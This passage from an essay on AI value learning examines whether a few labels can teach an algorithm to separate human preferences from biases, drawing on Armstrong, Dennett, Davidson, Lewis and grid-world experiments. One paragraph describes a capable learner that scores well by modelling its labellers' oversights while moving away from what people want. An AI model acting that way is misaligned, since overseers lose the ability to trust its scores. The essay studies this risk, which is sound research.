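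Oeberst and Imhoff's proposal would reduce the number of labels needed but make the categories less clear. If a woman judges her own group kindly because she believes its members are good, it is hard to say whether to label her judgment a bias or a belief. Under Armstrong's definition, the slanted processing would be a bias, but acting on the resulting belief would not. Oeberst and Imhoff offer their framework for discussion rather than as an established result.

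*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* groups biases differently, treating many of them as wrong weightings in a single process of updating beliefs. People who overweight what they already think show anchoring, confirmation bias and a preference for the status quo. People who overweight vivid new evidence neglect base rates, for instance by ignoring how rare a disease is when a test comes back positive. A learner that knew the right weights could recognise both kinds of bias with one rule.

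Other evidence suggests there are many separate kinds of bias. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* examined anchoring, framing (responding to how a choice is worded), the certainty effect (overvaluing sure things) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). People who were more susceptible to one bias were not similarly susceptible to another, which suggests that several psychological processes are involved. That weakens the case for a single mechanism, but biases that affect different people could still share a feature that an algorithm could learn to recognise.

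The figure of 200 kinds is only an illustration. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* notes that one author listed 53 biases, and those would be only part of the total, because preferences and beliefs come in kinds too. The total also depends on how finely we choose to divide them, since anchoring on a house price and anchoring on a prison sentence could count as one kind or two.

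*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* counts dimensions of human values instead of kinds. It argues that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels, so a short list of numbers might describe what a person wants. Using a standard bound for inverse reinforcement learning, it estimates that values with 10 dimensions would take about 200 times fewer demonstrations to learn than values with 1,000. Even with 10 dimensions, learning would take roughly 100 million demonstrations when the person plans about a hundred steps ahead. The author is confident in the direction of the effect but not in the numbers.

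A commenter objected that a concept represented in few dimensions may still need a long description. A language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction among its internal activations, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number is enough only for a model that already has the concept. Likewise, the number of labels needed depends on what the algorithm has learned before it receives any.

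### A sentence worth hundreds of labels

Armstrong's suggested instruction, to take a collection of psychology papers as roughly true, could require very little information. Picking one collection out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. If the papers cover all 200 kinds and are right on nine in ten of them, the algorithm goes from guessing to 90 per cent accuracy, whereas twenty separate labels would have taken it only to 40 per cent. The optimistic scenario relies on this calculation.

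Other short assumptions could settle many cases at once. *Normative assumptions* discusses the assumption that stated regret is accurate, which would classify as a mistake anything people sincerely say they wish they hadn't done. It then considers trusting what people say in general, but notes that people sometimes lie or mislead. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions a possible assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts. An algorithm could then learn how people lie by checking their factual claims against the world, and apply what it learned to their claims about what they want.

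The 10 bits only specify which collection to use. The algorithm must also recognize that "sunk cost fallacy" applies to a man who sits through a dull film because he paid for the ticket. Assuming the papers are "roughly true" also leaves some questions open, since a large collection would include both papers that trace biases to common causes and papers that find separate ones. The algorithm would need a way to choose between them. If a person has to settle each such conflict, the short assumption would have to be expanded to include a long list of rulings.

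*Alignment By Default* explains how an algorithm might already have the concepts it needs. Neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal representation of trees without being told what a tree is, because the concept helps them predict. The essay puts the chance that a broad class of such systems would also develop a simple representation of human values at about 70 per cent. Labels would then only have to identify that representation. "Human values" here means what people want, so a representation of them would already separate wants from errors.

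However, the labels record what particular people said when asked, so an algorithm could fit them better by modelling those people, including their oversights, than by modelling human values. The route described in *Alignment By Default* therefore needs labels that are good enough to indicate the right concept but too noisy for the algorithm to work out how people produced them. The essay concedes that such labels may not exist. Even if the representation exists, the essay gives this route only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success.

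### Six tests

For the pessimistic scenario, Armstrong himself predicted large errors away from the labelled examples and a supply of adversarial examples. The other predictions below follow from the number of labels needed.

| Test | Optimistic scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels a few at a time | Accuracy rises steeply and levels off near the rate at which people agree with each other | Accuracy rises slowly with each label, or levels off early at a poor rate |
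| Label some biases and test on biases of another kind | The algorithm does nearly as well on the new kinds as on the old | It does little better than guessing on the new kinds |
| Use the same labels with and without the text corpus | The corpus helps a great deal | The corpus supplies little beyond verdicts it states outright |
| Give different small labelled sets to different learners | They agree on new cases | They disagree away from their own labels |
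| Search for counterexamples | Clear errors become rare, and each correction fixes many cases | Ordinary cases keep producing errors, and each correction fixes few |
| Give the same labels to a more capable learner | Its verdicts improve | It predicts behaviour better, but its verdicts do not improve |

Accuracy can rise steeply at first in both scenarios. With the groups that are 60 per cent one category, a few labels would take the algorithm from 33 to 60 per cent, and it would stay there until somebody began labelling exceptions. A researcher who saw only the first part of the curve might take this for success, so the level where the curve flattens is more informative than its initial slope. The essay on low-dimensional values proposes looking for the bend itself, which it places at around 150 comparisons if values have about 10 dimensions. According to the elephant objection, a bend there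 would measure how much the algorithm still had to learn rather than how complicated values are.

The test of transfer needs kinds of bias that differ from the labelled ones, since success on new anchoring questions would prove little if the labels already covered anchoring. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists 41 heuristics and biases for which researchers have tasks that measure individual differences, so one could label examples of anchoring and sunk costs and test on outcome bias. In a weaker form of the optimistic scenario, labels carry over within a family, from one group bias to another, but not to anchoring. The test should also include harmless preferences that look odd, such as the angler's habit of returning his fish. Otherwise an algorithm that called every odd act a bias would score well.

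Research on training people to avoid their own biases offers little guidance here. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found 12 studies that adequately tested whether such training lasted or carried over to other contexts. Only one tested whether it carried over, and it found some signs that it did. The paper did not count better performance on similar test questions as transfer, which is a sensible rule for algorithms too. The evidence is of limited use here because avoiding a bias is a different skill from recognising one, and carrying training over to a new context does not show that it would carry over to a new bias.

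If Armstrong is right that the labels unlock the corpus, the corpus should be of little use for sorting wants from errors when there are no labels. After the first few labels, an algorithm with the corpus should do much better than one without it. If the corpus instead helps by the same modest amount however many labels there are, it is working as extra data and the labels are not unlocking it. A third algorithm could receive an equally large corpus about chemistry, to check that the benefit of the original corpus comes from its information about people.

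Researchers can compare learners that have different labelled sets without knowing the right answers. In the 200-kind example with independent verdicts, two learners that each saw a different twenty kinds would agree on about a third of all kinds, as they would by chance. In the optimistic scenario, they would agree on nearly all of them. Disagreement is strong evidence against the optimistic scenario, but agreement is only weak evidence for it, because two learners with the same design and the same reading may make the same mistakes.

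Finding some counterexamples would not be strong evidence for the pessimistic scenario either. Image classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs very well still fail on pictures altered to fool them, even though cats and dogs are not entangled. The evidence would be stronger if the counterexamples were ordinary and easy to find. If an algorithm classifies the widow's place-setting as an error, and after a correction makes the same mistake about a man who talks to his late wife's photograph, it has learned very little from the correction.

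The test with a more capable learner addresses the part of Armstrong's argument that depends on assuming the pessimistic scenario. If that learner gives better verdicts on unfamiliar kinds of case with the same labels, a lack of labels was not the only problem. Capability may matter less than whether the learner divides up the world as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who studied how AI systems might learn a person's values quickly and safely, list better learning from few examples among the known benefits of human-like representations. *Alignment By Default* describes the danger that a very capable learner might model the people who gave the labels so well that its score rises even as it moves away from what anyone wants. Only a test whose answers don't come from those people would reveal this.

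### Who marks the answers

Five of the six tests need an answer key, and people disagree about the answers. Armstrong concedes that humans have trouble telling the three categories apart in many situations. If a party supporter writes an angry letter about a fair newspaper report, one person may say that she has a false belief about the paper, another that she read the report in a biased way, and a third that she wants to see her party praised.

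The wording of the question changes the answers too. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* describes an experiment in which some participants said whether dogs in pictures had particular features, and others said whether the dogs were fit to live in an apartment. People were more likely to report a feature that broke the apartment rule than to say that a dog with that feature broke it. Models trained on the two sets of answers performed very differently. Similarly, markers might readily agree that a buyer's offer moved with an irrelevant number but hesitate to say that she made a mistake.

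One remedy is to keep only the cases on which markers agree. This makes scoring easy but biases the test towards the optimistic scenario, because it removes the cases in which wants and errors are hardest to separate. A fairer method is to keep the disputed cases and compare the algorithm with a person. If two people give the same verdict 80 per cent of the time, an algorithm that agrees with each of them 80 per cent of the time does as well as they do on average. Researchers should still check the disputed cases separately, since an algorithm could reach the same average while making absurd errors on easy ones.

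Having the algorithm predict how many markers will choose each answer would account for their disagreement. But it would also reward the algorithm for modelling the markers, which *Alignment By Default* warns about. Experiments with simulated people avoid this problem because a programmer writes their preferences and biases and so knows the correct answers. The drawback is that the programmer also decides how separable the categories are.

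### Textbook answers

An algorithm trained on a psychology textbook can identify anchoring as a bias without being able to recognise a bias that the book leaves out. This is a particular problem for the tests of transfer and of the corpus. The test items from the inventory of 41 heuristics and biases are on a public website, so they may already be in the corpus.

The learner may use the textbook, since the optimistic scenario depends on it. A book that names 53 biases gives 53 labels to a learner that only memorizes them, which would leave 147 kinds unlabelled in the 200-kind example. The book would support the optimistic scenario only if reading about those 53 improved the learner's verdicts on the other 147.

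The most direct check is to remove everything about certain biases from the corpus, train a model on the rest, and test it on those biases. This is expensive, and the removal is hard to complete because novels and advice columns describe sunk costs without using the term. Replacing familiar test items with new stories is cheaper, though a capable model may still recognise the textbook pattern in them.

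A test is harder to pass by memorisation if it alters a familiar case so that the right answer changes. For example, a man keeps a failing restaurant open, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy. In one version, he says he can't bear to waste what he has spent. In another, he has written off the money but promised his dying brother to stay open until the end of the year. An algorithm that has memorised the textbook will call both a bias, while most people would probably call the second a preference. Test-writers can also invent a bias. For instance, a shopper might pick the worse of two umbrellas whenever the shop assistant is left-handed, and afterwards be unable to understand why. No textbook covers this case, so the algorithm would have to classify her choice without a memorised answer.

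## Thought experiments on chocolate prices, other minds and texts

The umbrella shopper seems to make a mistake because her choice depends on the assistant's left hand, which has nothing to do with umbrellas. But people's choices depend on many small details, and we don't call them all mistakes. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three details that each change what someone will pay for chocolate.

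### Three reasons to pay more

In each of three cases, a single detail changes the price that buyers offer for chocolates. In the first, an experimenter asks a buyer whether she would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asks what she would really pay. The digits influence her answer, an effect called anchoring bias. In the second, buyers offer less to a very rude seller than to an ordinarily polite one. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and another is disgusting.

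Armstrong expects almost everyone to call the first case a bias and almost nobody to call the third case one. He expects people to disagree about the rude seller, whose manners don't change the chocolate but may be fair to consider when dealing with him. One reader wondered whether a rude seller who is still in business must have excellent chocolate, in which case his manners would affect the price by changing what the buyer believes about the chocolate. Armstrong ran no experiment, so both the prices and the verdicts in the second and third cases are his predictions.

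If he is right, an algorithm that sorted price differences only by their form would put the digits and the taste in the same category. But an algorithm could also use the fact that the buyer will taste what is in the bar and not her social security number. Given one labelled example of each, it might conclude that a detail is part of a preference if it affects the experience of eating the bar. This rule would misclassify a buyer who pays extra for fair-trade chocolate that tastes the same. It would also need an exception for numbers that carry information, such as the price of a similar bar. The example shows that form is not enough to separate a bias from a taste, but not that a rule based on content would keep needing exceptions.

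### A modeller and an assessor

Armstrong later described a simplified human to explain how anchoring differs from taste. The agent has two parts, a *modeller* and an *assessor*, and both receive everything the agent sees. The modeller lists the variables that matter and sends them to the assessor. The assessor returns a price, and the agent states it.

The agent first watches one of two film scenes. In one, a character wondering what to pay for a chocolate bar spins a wheel, which stops at £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character eats a bar, and the scene shows whether it contains nuts. An experimenter then asks the agent what it would pay for the same bar. The agent offers £1 after the low number or the bar without nuts, and £3 after the high number or the bar with nuts. Its behaviour therefore gives no reason to treat the two scenes differently.

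The two cases differ inside the agent. After the nut scene, the modeller sends the assessor the question and a variable that records whether the bar has nuts. After the wheel scene, it sends only the question, and the number changes the price because the film also reaches the assessor directly. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that, roughly, what the modeller passes on reflects a preference, and anything that changes the assessor's price without going through the modeller is a bias. Anchoring then counts as a bias, and the liking for nuts probably as a preference.

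He also describes a second agent that names exactly the same prices but has the opposite wiring.

| | Wheel scene | Nut scene |
|---|---|---|
| What the first agent's modeller sends | The question | The question, and whether the bar has nuts |
| Verdict on the first agent | Bias | Preference |
| What the second agent's modeller sends | The question, and which number came up | The question |
| Verdict on the second agent | Preference | Bias |

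Armstrong accepts both verdicts on the second agent, though he wouldn't call it human. The pair proves that two agents can share a policy, and even the same kinds of parts, yet want different things under the same normative assumption. As with the two programs for the poker player, the verdicts hold only if the parts do what their names suggest, which Armstrong asks the reader to assume.

The assumption works rather well for the rude seller. If a buyer notices his rudeness and decides not to reward it, her lower offer reflects a preference. It reflects a bias if his manners spoil her mood and she offers less without knowing why. People may disagree about this case because they imagine different buyers.

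The assumption gives questionable results in other cases. Suppose a buyer prefers bars with a trace of vanilla that she can't identify. The vanilla affects her price without going through the modeller, so the assumption classifies an ordinary taste as a bias. If a landlord knowingly turns away tenants of another race, their race affects his decision through the modeller, so his racism counts as a preference. If a buyer takes the number on the wheel for a hint about what chocolate costs, the number affects her price through the modeller, so her false belief also counts as a preference. Each of these cases would need a further assumption.

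### Biases of different forms

Even a repaired version would cover only biases that, like anchoring, affect a judgment without going through the modeller. Armstrong thinks the other biases he named in 2020 differ from anchoring and from each other in their "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input a function takes and output it returns. He doesn't say what each signature is, but the differences are clear. Hindsight bias changes a person's memory of what she used to believe, the illusion of control is a false belief about her own influence, naive realism is a belief about all her other beliefs, and racial bias can work just like a dislike.

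In 2021 he published a longer list in *What are biases anyway*. The table gives seven of its entries, with invented examples from a chocolate shop.

| Bias | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | How a person works out consequences | He doesn't work out that the large bar costs more per gram |
| Noisy choice | How he selects an action | He usually takes the bar he likes best, but sometimes takes another |
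| Availability bias | How much weight he gives to things he knows | One story about mouldy chocolate outweighs years of good bars |
| Weakness of will | The weight of short-term wants against long-term ones | He eats tomorrow's bar tonight |
| Priming | Which considerations stand out | A poster of a cow draws his attention to the milk chocolate |
| Prejudice | Nothing else, since it has the form of a preference | He avoids a foreign seller and wishes that he didn't mind |
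| Feedback loop | The preferences themselves | An app recommends darker and darker chocolate until he wants nothing else |

Preferences have only a few forms, mostly comparisons ("x is better than y") or values ("x is worth 3"). An algorithm given these two forms could rule out many biases, but not prejudice. Armstrong adds that even a preference we endorse can become a bias. Someone who believes in both thrift and generosity can't fully satisfy both, so any single reward function that settles the conflict sacrifices part of one.

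He also warns that some theories risk circularity by defining a person's true preferences as what remains after we remove the biases. In his example, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* equates preferences with what people would choose if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control. If a bias is then defined as a departure from pursuing those preferences, each definition depends on the other.

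The variety of forms is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Armstrong says that most of these biases can also be written in other forms, and that any bias could probably fit the planner notation, which describes every bias as a difference between the person's planner and a perfectly rational one. A bias's form therefore depends partly on the notation. Dissimilar biases might also share a cause, as Oeberst and Imhoff proposed. According to the blog post *A Paper on Bias* (2015), Martin Hilbert traces eight biases to noise in the brain's information channels.

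The members of a category also don't have to resemble one another for someone to learn it. Dandelions, bindweed and oak seedlings have little in common botanically, but anyone who knows what a gardener wants to grow can identify most of the weeds without a list. Biases are similar, because Armstrong defines them as departures from pursuing what a person wants. A few examples might be enough for an algorithm that was already given the person's wants, but the algorithm in his scenarios has to recognise biases to infer those wants.

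### What looking inside would add

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not unless we also had a function that could take a snapshot of the brain and return the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Armstrong replied with a second post distinguishing levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, we can learn the agent's whole policy by putting it in any situation and seeing what it does. *White-box* access also reveals its algorithm, including its parts and what they send to each other. *Labelled white-box* access adds what the parts mean, for example which one holds the beliefs and which one selects actions. One commenter compared unlabelled white-box access to running a program step by step with all its variable names replaced by random strings. People have a mixture of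 these kinds of access to one another. We observe behaviour, and our theory of mind supplies some labels, such as fear when someone freezes on stage.

Armstrong thinks that a preference for simple explanations is very effective at choosing among the many algorithms that can produce the same behaviour, but he does not think it can choose the labels for an algorithm's parts. In his diagram of an agent, observations feed into beliefs and preferences, which both feed into an action selector. If the labels only have to fit this diagram, we can swap "beliefs" and "preferences". We can also shrink the belief and preference parts to wires and call everything else the action selector. This second labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the parts begin and end. It is essentially the indifferent decomposition, in which Nora wants nothing and acts by rote.

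Further requirements exclude some of these labellings. If we require beliefs to change faster than preferences as information comes in, we can no longer swap the two. We might add that a sudden change in what somebody wants usually comes with a personal crisis. Armstrong hopes that enough requirements would leave only labellings that people recognise as right. He insists that people have to supply these requirements, because observation can reveal at most the algorithm, not its labels.

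A commenter disputed Armstrong's claim about simplicity. Programmers shorten their code by dividing it into reusable parts, so a description that includes a boundary can be shorter than one without it. When two hockey teams switch sides for the second period, we can describe what happens more easily if we have kept what each team wants separate from how it plays. The commenter concluded that an AI would find the concept of preference useful for the same reason that people do. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description is probably not the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that people may find the concept useful only because they already have a theory of mind. He agreed that the question needed empirical study. The hockey example is persuasive partly because the rules of the game define what each team is trying to do, and a person's life has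 no comparable rules.

### Preferences as an onlooker's interpretation

Another objection in the comments was that labelling the parts of a brain presupposes that preferences are one of the parts. Perhaps the brain contains only quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and

preferences = *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*),

where only the people looking on ever compute *f*. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting robots and other people. He thought that they might still be a natural concept once somebody had defined them well.

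Armstrong had already defended this view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, which builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take Dennett's *intentional stance* towards something, we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Dennett chose between stances by how well they predict. We can predict a planet's motion from physics, and when an alarm clock will ring from what it is for, but to predict a person we usually have to attribute beliefs and desires to them. Armstrong's *preference stance* is instead meant to find out what people want so that a machine can satisfy it, and the interpretation that predicts best need not be the best one for that purpose.

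The onlooker objection is compatible with both of Armstrong's scenarios. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which, he noted in *Real Patterns*, some of his critics thought were obviously fictions and others thought were obviously real. A centre of gravity isn't a physical part of an object, but a short formula gives its position, and everyone who uses the formula gets the same answer. If *f* is like this formula, a few examples might be enough to learn it. But in *True Believers*, Dennett also described the view that asking whether somebody has a particular belief is like asking whether he has style or talent, rather than whether he has a virus. If preferences are like style, *f* may vary between onlookers, and a label would reflect the labeller as much as the person. Which scenario is right depends on how complicated *f* is and how much onlookers agree on it, and the comments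 don't settle either question.

Dennett thought that an observer who ignored beliefs and desires would miss something real. He imagined a Martian who predicts people by physics alone. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that an ordinary person's successful prediction would look miraculous to the Martian, because it picks out patterns that survive countless physical disturbances. If so, finding these patterns would help an algorithm get good at predicting people. But Dennett accepted that two sets of beliefs and desires may predict the same behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which set is right.

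A reader called Veedrac objected to Armstrong's view, arguing that he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony and that anyone who denies it is wrong about the world. He compared preferences to temperature. We could number temperatures so that higher numbers meant colder things, and simplicity would not favour either scale, but some things would still be hotter than others. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any particular preferences. He thought it was enough that people can define their preferences through their own empathy, which a machine would have to acquire. Neither had a proof. Veedrac's appeal to what we plainly know about ourselves is convincing for agony, but it does little to settle whether a buyer who offers a rude seller less is expressing a preference.

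### Reading Herodotus

Books may not avoid the problem of labelling the brain, even though writers often state outright what people want and what they get wrong. Armstrong illustrates this with a quotation that a website credits to the Greek historian Herodotus, according to which civil strife is as much worse than a war fought by a united people as war is worse than peace. Before adding this ranking to a list of human preferences, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how warfare and people's wants have changed since. To answer, she would draw on what she already knows about preferences, beliefs and biases.

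An algorithm without that knowledge can use the *speech-act reading*, which treats a text only as behaviour to be predicted. Armstrong compares this to how we should listen to a dishonest politician, from whom we learn what he wants to say rather than what is true. Suppose a woman writes in her memoirs that she was a fool to sell her house. We would normally conclude that the sale was a mistake. On the speech-act reading, she wanted to sell the house and later wanted to write that sentence. If she also writes in her diary that the memoirs were sincere, she wanted to write that too. One of the simplest explanations of everything she does is that she is always rational and all her writing is speech acts. According to Armstrong, this holds even if we add the policies of every other human being.

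This part of the argument is sound, because it applies the 2017 theorem to writing. More text can't refute the speech-act reading, since each new text is more behaviour to explain. But the theorem describes a learner without normative assumptions, and the labelled set supplies some. Armstrong's pessimistic conclusion therefore also requires that a few labels are not enough for the algorithm to start interpreting texts properly. His reason is that the algorithm would have to know about minds before it could learn about them from texts.

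A circle of this kind is harmless if each round of reading improves the categories. Suppose the algorithm misclassifies 30 cases in 100 after learning from the labels. If each pass through the library halves its errors, fewer than 2 will remain after four passes. If its misreadings instead increase its errors by a fifth each time, the number will rise to about 62. Armstrong's argument shows that the first categories have to be good enough, but not how good they have to be or whether a few labels can make them so. It would not be reassuring if the categories stopped changing, because an algorithm that has adopted the speech-act reading can also go through the whole library without finding any reason to revise it.

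### Radical interpretation

Philosophers of language described a similar circle in the 1970s. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter who starts from scratch must work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time, because the evidence contains no detailed information about her beliefs. His solution, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas quote in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, is to find a method "for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". The *principle of charity* provides this method. When a stranger says "Es regnet" in the rain, the interpreter assumes that she believes it is raining, as most people would. He infers that her sentence probably means "It is raining" and checks his guess the next time it rains.

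Charity works like a normative assumption, because the interpreter starts with it rather than learning it by watching the stranger. It still leaves some questions open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by the word, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either account as long as he stuck to it, much as he might choose between Fahrenheit and centigrade. That may be enough for understanding her, but somebody helping her buy a ring has to decide whether to bring her an emerald when she asks for a blue stone, or to tell her that emeralds are green.

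In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of each of his particles. The interpreter has complete white-box access to Karl but no labels. Lewis asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and he proposed six constraints on the answer.

His version of charity is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place. The same method of learning from evidence should account for our beliefs and Karl's, given the evidence each of us has, and the same basic values should account for our desires and his, given those beliefs. The match is only approximate, since Karl may have learned to like raw eel. A second constraint, the *Rationalization Principle*, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he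 does. The other four constraints mostly concern language.

These constraints exclude some of the strange accounts of Nora, who says she wants salad and then eats cake. The account on which she always picks the worst option violates the Rationalization Principle. If she wants to say "salad" and eat cake, she is perfectly rational, but charity counts against this account because few people want to say a word for its own sake. The account on which she is weak-willed fits charity better but the Rationalization Principle worse. Lewis asks only that the principles hold more or less, so he can allow for her weakness, but he doesn't say how much irrationality to accept for the sake of more familiar desires. He grants that different compromises may lead to different answers, and he mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Lewis's principles are therefore least definite when wants conflict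 with actions, which is where Armstrong needs an answer.

The words "what we would want in his place" refer to a great deal of knowledge about us, so the fact that Lewis lists only six principles may not support the optimistic scenario. Lewis foresaw the complaint that charity relies only on our own opinion, and he asked whether we should go by an opinion that we don't hold. This is a good answer for a human interpreter, but a machine has no human opinion to go by until it gets one from somewhere. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, add that three people with different beliefs and desires would charitably interpret the same woman in three different ways. They also argue that to apply Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter must already know what evidence she has and what she believed before she got it.

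Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the Rationalization Principle can't separate beliefs from desires either. In the decision theory that Lewis relied on, choices reveal only the product of how probable someone thinks an outcome is and how much she wants it. Suppose a woman will pay £1 for a voucher that gives her a chocolate bar if it snows tomorrow, £1 for a voucher that gives her one if it doesn't, and £2 for a bar in either case. She may think the chance of snow is a half and value the bar at £2 whatever the weather. Or she may think the chance is a quarter, and value the bar at £4 if it snows and £1.33 if it doesn't. Both explanations fit all three prices. Bets for money wouldn't settle which is right if money, too, might be worth more to her in the snow. Charity favours the first explanation, because few people want a chocolate bar three times as much when it snows, though the second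 would be less far-fetched for a cup of hot chocolate.

Some versions of decision theory remove this ambiguity, but according to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson they either require more consistency than real people have or depend on information that the interpreter can't get. Both writers set aside theories that describe how people actually choose, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, partly because researchers developed these theories by studying people whose language they shared.

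Lewis would have answered that some constraints were missing. He wrote that if anyone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but substantially different interpretations of Karl, this would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and said his account was otherwise neutral about how far the facts fix an answer. Armstrong could agree that the right assumptions exist and still doubt that a few examples would convey them.

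Lewis also insisted that the constraints consist of common-sense platitudes, because specialised scientific findings would define different concepts from the everyday ones. Armstrong's text corpus, however, includes psychology papers. The two views are compatible if common sense determines what counts as a want and psychology adds facts about what people want. But then the papers can't supply the first rough categories, which have to come from the labels.

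Colin McGinn rejected the idea that interpretation needs charity. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology* (1986), he proposed that an interpreter should first work out what a person perceives, and only then attribute beliefs and meanings to her. This method might show, for instance, that a buyer never saw the nuts in the bar. It would not separate anchoring from taste, because a buyer can see the number on the wheel as clearly as the nuts.

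### Borrowing the human theory of mind

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were a unique being. Karl lives among other people, who interpret him every day without a list of constraints. Armstrong suggests using the ability that lets them do this as a way out of the circle.

Armstrong draws a brain with a component he calls the "Human Agency Interpreter", which is basically our theory of mind. It relies heavily on empathy, projecting our own preferences and beliefs onto other people. An algorithm that isolated this component could apply it to a person and use the result, without separately learning what preferences and biases are. In the optimistic scenario, a few examples and the Wikipedia page on theory of mind are enough for the algorithm to extract a reasonable copy of the component.

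The pessimist replies that theory of mind is entangled too. To find it, the algorithm would have to distinguish the brain activity that interprets a rude seller from the activity of being annoyed with him, which already requires a theory of mind. Armstrong suggests informally that an algorithm that could easily find any one of preferences, theory of mind and the related parts could easily find the others. He does not prove this, and the claim that theory of mind is entangled rests on a hypothetical diagram of the brain.

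The pessimist's reply also assumes that the algorithm has to find theory of mind inside the brain. People constantly tell one another that they are being foolish or have got something wrong, and an algorithm might learn to predict these verdicts without knowing how the brain produces them. Experiments would have to show how well machines can do this. Predicting the verdicts would not rule out the speech-act reading, so the algorithm would need one more normative assumption, that it should accept such verdicts as true. Where nearly everyone agrees, as Armstrong expects for the social security digits, this assumption could be enough. For the rude seller, the algorithm would predict several conflicting verdicts, and the assumption would not determine which to accept.

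## Experiments with simulated people and few labels

Programmers know the preferences of the people they simulate, whereas nobody can look up what the rude seller's customer wants. They can therefore use simulations to test whether an algorithm recovers the right preferences and how much help it needs.

### Donuts on the way to a café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm that infers preferences, false beliefs and one kind of bias together from short walks across a grid of streets. In one walk, a man takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop was closer to where he started, so he would probably have gone there if he had wanted a donut all along.

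The algorithm can explain his walk by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. Suppose that *k* is 1, the donut shop is four steps away and the café is six. The man sets out for the café if it is worth more than 1.4 times as much to him as a donut. Once the shop is one step away and the café three, he gives in unless the café is worth at least twice as much. So his walk suggests he values the café between 1.4 and 2 times as much as the donut. A woman with the same preferences who knows she would give in might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

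The algorithm describes each possible person by what they want, what they believe about which places are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee this, and how randomly they act. It starts by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | walk) ∝ P(walk | person) × P(person).

If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the woman may have gone that way because she thought it was open. The algorithm also assigns a probability to this explanation.

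In another test, somebody visits the donut chain twice and the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points either way. The algorithm's explanations matched people's more clearly. When 71 people wrote down why somebody had taken one of the two routes, their top three explanations for each route were also the algorithm's top three.

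These comparisons measure agreement with human judges, not with a known truth, and Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority. Their algorithm needed no labels because they had given it formulas for beliefs and discounting, and those formulas are normative assumptions. It could not have discovered a bias that the formulas left out. If the man had gone into the donut shop because of a large number on a sign, the algorithm would have had to attribute his visit to tastes, beliefs, discounting or noise.

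### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of formulas for human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an algorithm could instead learn how people plan.

The experiments simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person was rational. Two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, but only one of them anticipated this when planning. Another looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that each move would go as intended, and one was underconfident. Adding a noisy version of each made twelve people.

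Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model how a person plans. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner can be anything, so they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in every grid. They also gave one learner the person's rewards in 7,000 grids and had it infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They gave another learner none of the rewards, but started it with a network trained to imitate a rational planner, which it adjusted to fit the person's behaviour.

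Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each learner predicted a person's moves after the grid's walls had changed. The prediction scores are low partly because several moves are often equally good.

| What the learner did | True reward earned, average for all twelve people | Moves predicted correctly for the rational person |
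|---|---|---|
| Assumed that people are rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned the planner without known rewards, starting from a rational one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Did the same without the rational start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

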